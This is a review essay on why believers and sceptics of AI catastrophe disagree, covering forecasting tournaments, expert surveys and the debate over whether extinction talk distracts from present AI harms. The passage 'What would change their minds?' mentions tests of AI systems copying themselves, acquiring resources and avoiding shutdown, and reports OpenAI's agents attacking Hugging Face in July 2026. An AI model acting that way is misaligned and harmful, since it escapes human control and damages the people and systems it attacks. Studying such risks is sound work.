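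## How do believers and doubters differ when they are compared?

If a mechanism such as deference or wishful thinking explains why some people worry about AI catastrophe, those people should differ in some way from people who don't. They might hold different values, make worse forecasts or respond differently to good arguments. Researchers have looked for all three differences, but in separate studies with mostly different participants.

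### Values and temperament

Effective altruists have unusual moral values. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 demographically similar members of the public. Effective altruists and organ donors both cared about a wider range of people than the public did and agreed more strongly that we should help others impartially. But effective altruists expressed less concern for friends and family than either other group, and placed less value on authority, reciprocity and property.

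Effective altruists were also much more willing to accept instrumental harm, or harming a few people to benefit many more. On average, they scored 0.96 standard deviations above the public and 1.18 above the organ donors. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical effective altruist accepts such harm more readily than about five in six members of the public. The movement's founding texts reject instrumental harm, so members may have held this attitude before they joined, although they could also have picked it up from one another.

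Someone who would accept harm to a few for the sake of many may find it easier to put a possible catastrophe ahead of people who need help now. Law and colleagues did not test this, because their questionnaires covered moral values and giving, not AI. Stated values also did not fully predict behaviour. Effective altruists who believed more strongly in impartial helping were no more likely than other members to give a real dollar to the more effective cause.

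Surveys by Lucius Caviola and colleagues are more relevant to how people choose between causes. They identified two traits that make people receptive to effective altruism. "Expansive altruism" is a willingness to give up time or money for distant strangers, and "effectiveness-focus" is a preference for whatever does the most good, even when another option feels better. On scales from 1 to 7, 81 per cent of 226 effective altruists averaged at least 5 for both traits, compared with 14 per cent of an American online sample.

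Of these effective altruists, 48 per cent put longtermism or existential risk first and 34 per cent put global poverty first. The longtermists scored higher on expansive altruism (5.9 against 5.3, about two-thirds of a standard deviation) and on effectiveness-focus (6.2 against 5.8, about half a standard deviation). This doesn't fit the suspicion that longtermists want an excuse to ignore strangers in need. But one of the six statements about expansive altruism was that we should put a lot of emphasis on people who will live thousands of years from now. If longtermists rated that statement two points higher than the others did, it would account for more than half of the gap in expansive altruism.

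Effectiveness-focus also differs from a preference for long shots. Among 259 Americans, those more focused on effectiveness were only slightly more likely to choose a gamble with a higher expected value over a safer way of helping (a correlation of 0.16).

People who have pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity have a broadly similar profile. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*, reports that they are more open-minded than other people and concerned about a wider range of beings. We would not expect members of a closed sect to be open-minded, but open-mindedness could also make someone more receptive to a strange idea that is false.

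None of this research measures how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Caviola's category for longtermists combined all existential risks, so it doesn't even show how much priority people give to AI alone. Differences in values might therefore help explain how people rank the risk, but not how likely they think it is.

### A tournament of persuasion

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a four-month tournament that compared the probabilities given by 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

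The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that neither side persuaded the other much.

The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to extinction from nuclear weapons and from biological threats, although the difference was greatest for AI. Some of the disagreement is therefore not about AI. People who choose to study extinction may already have thought it likely. Superforecasters may have learned from questions about the next year or two that predictions of dramatic change are usually wrong.

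### Were the worried forecasters less accurate?

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
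| AI's score on a mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on a test of general knowledge (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on a test of reading long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts, who were the more worried group, predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters but did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, so the AI experts' better results may owe as much to enthusiasm for their own field as to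 insight into it.

The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The institute also found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy and how much risk they saw by 2100. If generally poor judgement caused the worry, the most worried participants should have made the worst forecasts, but they didn't. The least worried were no less accurate either, which counts against the view that doubters simply refuse to face facts.

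However, the test is weak. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which give forecasters little chance to show skill, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Someone who can predict next year's test scores may also have no special ability to predict whether machines will escape human control in 2070.

### Eight weeks of argument

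After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly understood the case for concern. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Rosenberg's team tested both suspicions in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people.

All the sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some members of this group. Participants read background material, debated on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

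| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

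Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments may not have been the main reason. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited an argument about the evidence, which concerned how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

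Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case explains little of the gap. The sceptics also took powerful AI seriously, giving a 30 per cent chance that within a thousand years it would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The concerned group's figure was not much higher, at 40 per cent. But the sceptics expected the danger to arrive much more slowly, leaving people more time to respond.

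Some sceptics disliked the label. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. The sceptics' median estimate of 0.12 per cent still amounts to almost 10 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. So people who disagree widely about the probability might still agree about what governments should do.

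### What would change their minds?

The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

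The change is small partly because people have already allowed for what they expect to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a worrying discovery will be made. She might raise her estimate to 3.4 per cent if it is made and lower it to 0.4 per cent if it isn't. The discovery would more than triple her estimate, but she would still be far below someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent.

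The sceptics generally said that theoretical arguments did not persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. OpenAI's agents gave such a demonstration when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though they did not show everything on METR's list. Asking the same 11 sceptics for new estimates would show whether they respond to evidence as they predicted.

Sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants tended to start from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several steps.

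Readers drew different conclusions from this in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One asked whether the concerned group trusted long arguments on every subject or only on AI, which would suggest special pleading. Another replied, in effect, that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while a doubter can point to the historical record. The reply is a fair explanation of why the two sides argue differently, but it doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable.

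The commenter most critical of the concerned group thought its members had a stronger motive for their view than the superforecasters had for theirs. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent. Superforecasters have a reputation for accuracy to protect, but nobody could check a forecast for 2100 in time to damage it. This difference in motive is therefore plausible, but the study gives no evidence that it affected anyone's estimate, and Rosenberg's team left open how much motivated reasoning had contributed on either side.

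They did notice one social influence. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People might follow their peers out of loyalty, or because they think people they trust would change their minds only after learning something important. The researchers thought the second explanation more likely but did not test it. They also did not measure personality, although they suspected that the sceptics were more conscientious because the sceptics answered emails and met deadlines more reliably.

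The choice of participants makes the lack of movement less surprising. The sceptics had already completed a four-month tournament and still put the risk below 1 per cent, so the study left out anyone whom the tournament had persuaded. Organisers chose the concerned participants partly for their ability to present the concerned view, which would tend to exclude people who were wavering. With 11 people on each side, the study shows that committed, well-informed opponents can understand each other and still disagree, but not how a typical computer scientist or donor would respond to the same arguments.

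### What do they disagree about?

The largest comparison of the two sides' reasoning uses the Lex Fridman podcast, on which technologists and scientists discuss AI. In *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used language models to extract arguments from 491 episodes. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then used the models to pair each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and to check each pair for claims that could not both be true.

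Some disagreements depend on others. Two speakers may disagree about whether safety research can keep up only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The researchers called the disagreement about speed a "root" because settling it would settle the other. For each type of claim, they compared its share of root disagreements with its share of all claims in the arguments. We would expect the two shares to match if people were equally likely to clash over every type of claim.

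| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now or was in the past | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

(Definitions make up the rest.)

Yann LeCun, a doubter, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a believer, are a typical example. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block attacks by other systems much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run without a single bug for a century or more, and humanity would get no second chance. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from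 its failures.

If the two sides differed mainly because one counted quadrillions of future people, we would expect more disagreement about values. The method can detect such disagreement. In discussions of AI companions, values made up 33.4 per cent of all disagreements, root or not, because speakers differed over whether a relationship with a machine could be good. But the guests who discussed existential risk were mostly debating whether AI is dangerous, not whether a donor should choose safety research over bed nets. People who agree that extinction is unacceptable can still differ over how much to sacrifice to prevent it.

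Across all the AI topics, pessimists' conclusions rested on 5.85 claims on average, compared with 5.47 for optimists. Long arguments leave more room for wishes to influence the conclusion, but on this evidence the two sides' arguments are almost equally long.

The study covers only the reasons people gave in public. Koçak and her colleagues state that they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and that stated reasoning may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. Kunda argued that people influenced by a wish still need a case that could persuade a neutral observer. Someone who wants AI to be safe, or wants it to be dangerous, would therefore also talk about causes and forecasts rather than a personal stake such as their job.

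The percentages also depend on classifications by language models. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable. They did not check the later stage, in which the models classified each pair's disagreements and identified which were roots. In most pairs, the two speakers never debated each other, and they might have resolved some differences if they had. Guests on one popular podcast may not represent AI experts in general, let alone effective altruists.

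### How far concern extends among AI researchers

Well-known experts' estimates of the risk range from zero to near certainty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun at 0 per cent, Hinton at about 50 per cent, and Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy at almost 100 per cent. Famous people with extreme views attract attention, so a list like this is a poor guide to what most researchers think.

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project with ties to the rationalist community, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It invited people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, whatever their views on risk. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.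 Only about 15 per cent of those invited replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

These answers make it hard to argue that concern exists only where effective altruists recruit, fund and befriend one another. Most respondents were people who published machine learning research, and many had careers that would suffer if governments stopped AI development. But a researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still spend her career on improving image recognition.

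The survey also contains some of the best evidence that thinking errors affect these estimates. AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or the same loss of power. This is only one way AI could lead to such an outcome, so its probability should be no higher than the probability in the broader question. Yet the median was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader question. No individual gave contradictory answers, since each group answered only one of the questions, but the respondents as a group appear to have committed the conjunction fallacy. Both estimates deserve little confidence because the median doubled when the wording changed.

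In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any objective, which is central to Carlsmith's argument. Many experts who dismissed the risk may not have considered one of the main arguments for it.

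Field's respondents fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't. This resembles the podcast debate, which Koçak and colleagues reduce to whether AI is designed by its makers or its behaviour emerges in ways they can't foresee. Finding the same divide with such different methods makes it more likely to be real.

Field's result could mean that the arguments convince people who learn them, as advocates of AI safety can argue, but it could also arise because worried people have more reason to study the subject. In the experiment with superforecasters, the sceptics read the arguments, questioned AI risk specialists and spent a median of 80 hours on the project, yet their final estimate of the risk was 0.12 per cent. Ignorance may explain why some experts are unconcerned, but learning the arguments does not make everyone worry.

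### Which explanations do the comparisons test?

These studies count most against explanations in which one side hasn't thought about the question. In 2023, the concerned and sceptical participants could each state the other side's case. In the tournament, people who saw a high risk were about as accurate on short-term questions as people who saw a low one.

The idea that very large numbers override judgement also looks weaker as an explanation of why the two sides disagree. At the end of the 2023 study, the concerned group's median estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Someone who relied on the number of future people would not need a probability as high as 20 per cent, since on Bostrom's figures a far smaller one would be enough. Large numbers could still explain why some longtermists would keep AI at the top of their list even if they accepted the sceptics' estimate. To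 find out, researchers would have to ask them what they would fund in that case.

Group influence fits some of the results for both the worried and the doubters, because both said they would be influenced if their peers changed their minds. A superforecaster who would reconsider if other superforecasters did is relying on her group as much as a safety researcher who would reconsider if her colleagues did.

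The comparisons provide little evidence for or against the explanations based on money, status or religious need. None of the studies related participants' estimates to their income, their standing among friends, their religious background or their fear of death. A sincere researcher and a self-deceived one could give the same forecast, defend it with the same claims about causes, and be equally unmoved by eight weeks of argument.

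## Does concern about catastrophe take attention or money from present harms?

Some critics are more concerned with the effects of fearing AI catastrophe than with the causes of that fear. Their distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Even before ChatGPT, specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues.

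The argument matters here because the psychological explanations are partly attempts to explain neglect of present harms. When someone ignores a suffering neighbour because of a speculative danger, it is natural to ask what has gone wrong with her judgement. There is less to explain if she worries about the danger and helps the neighbour too, though we would still need to explain why she thinks the danger is likely and ranks it first.

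### How one worry could displace another

The fullest account of how concern about catastrophe could take attention and money from present harms is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. The essay, by three academics at Canadian universities and a Google vice-president, argues that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a subject that grips some people soon occupies many more. A committee that hears about extinction from scientists and newspapers may spend a session on it that would otherwise have gone to surveillance or biased hiring software.

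Rules against one danger can also make another worse. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on openly releasing AI models make sense for someone who fears a runaway system, but could hinder efforts to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. They accept that some rules, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command, would serve both purposes.

Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms, while prioritising known harms does not impair work on preventing extinction. But limited attention would force a tradeoff in both directions, since an hour spent on biased software is an hour not spent on preventing extinction. Their claim would follow if solving today's problems also prevented the catastrophe. They largely believe it would, because they think a rogue AI would have to get past many points at which people could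 stop it. Someone who doubts that has no reason to accept that the tradeoff runs only one way.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, has a narrower objection. In AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from her 2023 book, she criticises people who minimise existing harms by saying that hypothetical ones are more important, which she writes "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She does not oppose preventing deadly AI, and suggests that companies which claim to fear their own tools could decline to release them. When Strickland asked her about superintelligence in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini said the "x-risk" that concerned her was "being excoded", or harmed by AI systems. Her examples included people dying slowly because AI had kept them from getting health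 care or housing.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that AI extinction also diverts attention from other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections, and from the good AI could do in medicine. They want people to take extinction seriously alongside these. But they don't measure any diversion, and a poll they cite gives little sign of one. When *Nature* asked 1,600 scientists about AI in research in 2023, a year of prominent warnings about extinction, 58 per cent said it could entrench bias and 55 per cent that it could make fraud easier. (A poll about research tools admittedly gave them little reason to bring up the end of the world.)

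### Which parts of the argument need evidence?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as it appears in the press. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has the four effects in the table. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

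| Claimed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment in AI | ChatGPT explains the boom more simply, and investment could also pay for work on present harms |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Executives have long dominated such debates, usually by playing risks down |
| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | There is limited evidence of this, and companies also respond to present failures that hurt their brands |
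| Politicians focus proposed laws on future AI | California and the Biden administration both acted on present harms |

All four are claims about cause and effect, so they need evidence. Whether the effects would add up to distraction is also partly an empirical question, because people who start paying attention to AI because of one danger may later learn about others.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported". That is fair, but in most cases they show only that evidence of an effect is missing. For example, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT was surely the main reason, but warnings about its power could have added to the excitement. They also concede that some distraction is possible. People who worry about bias may want companies to clean their training data, while people who worry about extinction may think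 this does nothing to prevent it. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training.

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that the distraction is deliberate. Cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, he writes, while AI executives talk up future dangers to make present ones seem minor. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the open letter's warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

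Kayser-Bril has a point about official language, since the Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. But lobbying, or a fear of falling behind America, could have turned von der Leyen against parts of the Act without any talk of extinction. The strategy would also be risky for the companies. Swoboda and colleagues note that frightened voters and politicians are likely to demand more regulation now, when the companies would be hoping for less.

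Calling concern about catastrophe a "distraction" implies that present harms receive less attention or money than they otherwise would, which nobody can observe directly. If spending on present harms rose from $100 million to $120 million in a year when extinction was in the news, but would otherwise have reached $140 million, talk of extinction would have cost them $20 million even though their funding grew. The word also implies that the newer concern deserves less attention than it gets, whereas someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would call the same shift overdue.

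### What alarming headlines do to readers

Experiments avoid the first of these problems, because researchers can compare people who saw a warning with similar people who did not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

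Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in the subject of the news. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

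Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing bias, misinformation or job losses than an existential catastrophe, and thought these harms were more likely. They rated the impact of present harms and existential catastrophe about equally. This is surprising, given that such a catastrophe could mean extinction, but it fits Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad.

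The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Significant after correcting for multiple tests? |
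|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one is statistically reliable. The seventh, a decrease in the second experiment, runs against the paper's title. People who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to matter less, though after correction the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (P = 0.051 against 0.05). The third, larger experiment did not replicate it. Judging from its P value, the true change there probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely,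 at least among Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so one or two chance results are to be expected.

A few headlines about extinction do not reliably make people worry less about present harms. But participants can rate both worries highly, while a legislator with time for one bill or a foundation with money for one applicant has to choose. The first two experiments also asked participants to rank the risks, which is closer to such a choice, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

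The experiments also can't show what happens to people who have discussed extinction for years, work on it and have friends who do the same. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* drew a less careful conclusion from the study, that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

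### What newspapers and lawmakers discuss

If extinction were crowding out other subjects, we might expect to see it first in the news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, covering January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to summarise the negative effects reported in each article, and it found 47,731 effects in 16,312 articles. About half of the articles they analysed covered risks to society. The share that covered existential risks ranged from 6.7 per cent in North America to 9.0 per cent in Europe.

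These shares are rough. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, and counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page. But *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that journalists concentrate on tangible harms more than researchers do. For instance, misinformation is more prominent in the news than in academic papers on AI risk, while safety failures in AI systems themselves get little coverage.

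Google searches for two terms tied to present harms, "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias", rose in 2023 after the release of GPT-4, two open letters and Hinton's departure from Google brought warnings of extinction into the mainstream. Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald's analysis that year of laws, web searches and funding. In it, a simple statistical model linked interest in existential risk to somewhat fewer searches about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League, with no clear effect on most other topics. The model is weak evidence because it assumes that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search. Several prominent critics of the warnings also gained Twitter followers faster than before, perhaps because the argument about extinction had brought them an audience.

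More recent evidence about lawmakers comes from the American states, which had passed more than 131 AI-related laws by 2024, up from one in 2016. Thirty-one states have set up committees to study AI, and *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from the 18 that had published them. Eleven reports (61 per cent) discussed discrimination and toxic content, eight (44 per cent) discussed misinformation, and none discussed the possibility of AI pursuing its own goals.

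Present harms still got less attention than Migineishvili and colleagues would like. The committees tended to treat risks briefly and vaguely, and gave more space to AI's benefits. Fear of extinction hardly appears in these reports, so optimism about AI is more likely to have distracted the committees from discrimination. State committees may, however, see extinction as a matter for national governments.

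There is more sign of displacement at the international level. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. That division is reasonable if those processes get as much political support as the summit did. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

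### When both concerns reach the same desk

People openly disagreed about which concern the US AI Safety Institute should put first. The institute, part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, was responsible for carrying out much of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In March 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and other groups wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, about the institute's work. They insisted that it begin with the ways AI is already hurting people. According to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), they were responding to a focus on "speculative" existential risks among some people in industry and government.

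The campaigners' worry was reasonable, because a new institute has a limited staff. Engineers who are testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon can't spend the same week testing whether it discriminates against job applicants. The letter is good evidence that campaigners saw the two kinds of work as competing, but it doesn't show that the institute dropped any work on present harms.

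In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB-1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues report that he thought the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. He also argued that it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. He thus used concern about other harms as an argument against a law on catastrophe, which is the kind of displacement that Richards and colleagues had said does not happen. That argument may not have decided the veto, since the industry had lobbied hard against the bill.

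Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the better example of the two concerns helping each other. It came five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction and covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". We can't know whether Biden would have acted as quickly without that spring's warnings, but the order gave people worried about discrimination much of what they wanted.

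Both sides suffered setbacks after the 2024 election. Migineishvili and colleagues recount that the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation. It also proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected. Such a moratorium threatens laws against biased hiring software as much as laws meant to prevent catastrophe. Campaigners for either kind of law face the same opponents, people who want few AI rules of any kind, so they have reason to cooperate even if they disagree about which danger is worse.

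### Money that donors can spend only once

Causes that share a fixed budget compete for money. A foundation that gives $10 million to alignment research can't spend it on bed nets or on a lawsuit over biased software. Effective altruists compare causes so that they can move money from one to another. According to Jecker and colleagues, MacAskill accepts that longtermism directs resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. For this money, the distraction argument doesn't depend on a psychological theory or experiment.

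How much money AI safety takes from present harms depends on where that money would have gone otherwise. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp cite Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety as a sign of where resources are going. But the funder's other main causes have been global health, farm animals and biosecurity, and nothing suggests that it would have spent the $336 million on algorithmic bias. Its AI grants are more likely to displace spending on global health, such as bed nets, though even that loss is hard to see because its giving to global health has also grown.

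Research on AI's present harms depends mostly on other donors, who did not stop giving when extinction became a popular subject. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million to efforts focused on present harms. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a $500 million programme over five years to give people more say in how AI develops.

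These few grants and large pledges make it unlikely that funding for present harms collapsed, but they can't show what the donors would have given if nobody had raised the risk of extinction. Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year is well below the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Critics can fairly call that lopsided, but if Coefficient stopped funding AI safety, groups working on bias would probably receive little of the money.

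People's careers are harder to replace than grants. A student who becomes an alignment researcher can't also spend those years fighting malaria or auditing hiring software. Some alignment researchers would otherwise have become software engineers or traders, so their choice takes nothing away from work on present harms. Others would have gone into global health. Measuring the loss would require asking applicants to AI safety programmes what they would do if they were turned down, and then checking what the rejected ones did.

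## When does explaining a belief count against it?

Even if a critic proved that most AI safety researchers worry about catastrophe because of their friends, their salaries or a lost faith, the researchers could still be right. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea of benzene's ring-shaped molecule from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Later evidence confirmed the ring, even though daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry.

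C. S. Lewis mocked a common form of this mistake in his 1941 essay "Bulverism". Meynell (2020), in *Echoes from Eternity 10. Introducing Ezekiel Bulver by C. S. Lewis*, finds the essay more relevant today than ever. Lewis invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, since he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain how they became so silly. Lewis objected that you must show a man is wrong before you explain why he is wrong. If a man claims to have a large bank balance and you suspect wishful thinking, you have to check his sums, because you can't learn what is in the account by studying his psychology.

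### Causes that undermine a belief

Some causes of a belief do give a person reason to doubt it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you discover that someone slipped you this pill, and that it is the only reason you hold the belief, you should stop relying on the belief, because the pill would have convinced you whatever had happened at Waterloo. But if you then read in a history book that Napoleon lost, you can believe it again.

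What philosophers call a debunking argument uses the cause of a belief to cast doubt on it. It succeeds only if the cause is unconnected with the belief's truth and the belief has no independent support. Many explanations don't meet the first condition. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that its name is Owen. The memory is both the cause of the belief and a good reason for it. Similarly, if someone worries about AI because she read about AI agents attacking a company, what she read is both the cause of her worry and evidence for it.

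Katia Vavova holds that learning about an influence on your belief should lower your confidence only if it gives you good reason, independent of the disputed belief, to think you are mistaken. She also warns debunkers against asking people to set aside too much. If you had to show that your eyesight was reliable without using anything you had ever seen, you would fail, but that is no reason to distrust your eyes. Likewise, a critic can't ask safety researchers to set aside everything they know about AI and then prove that their judgement of it is sound. The critic has to show that something about how the researchers formed their belief tends to produce errors.

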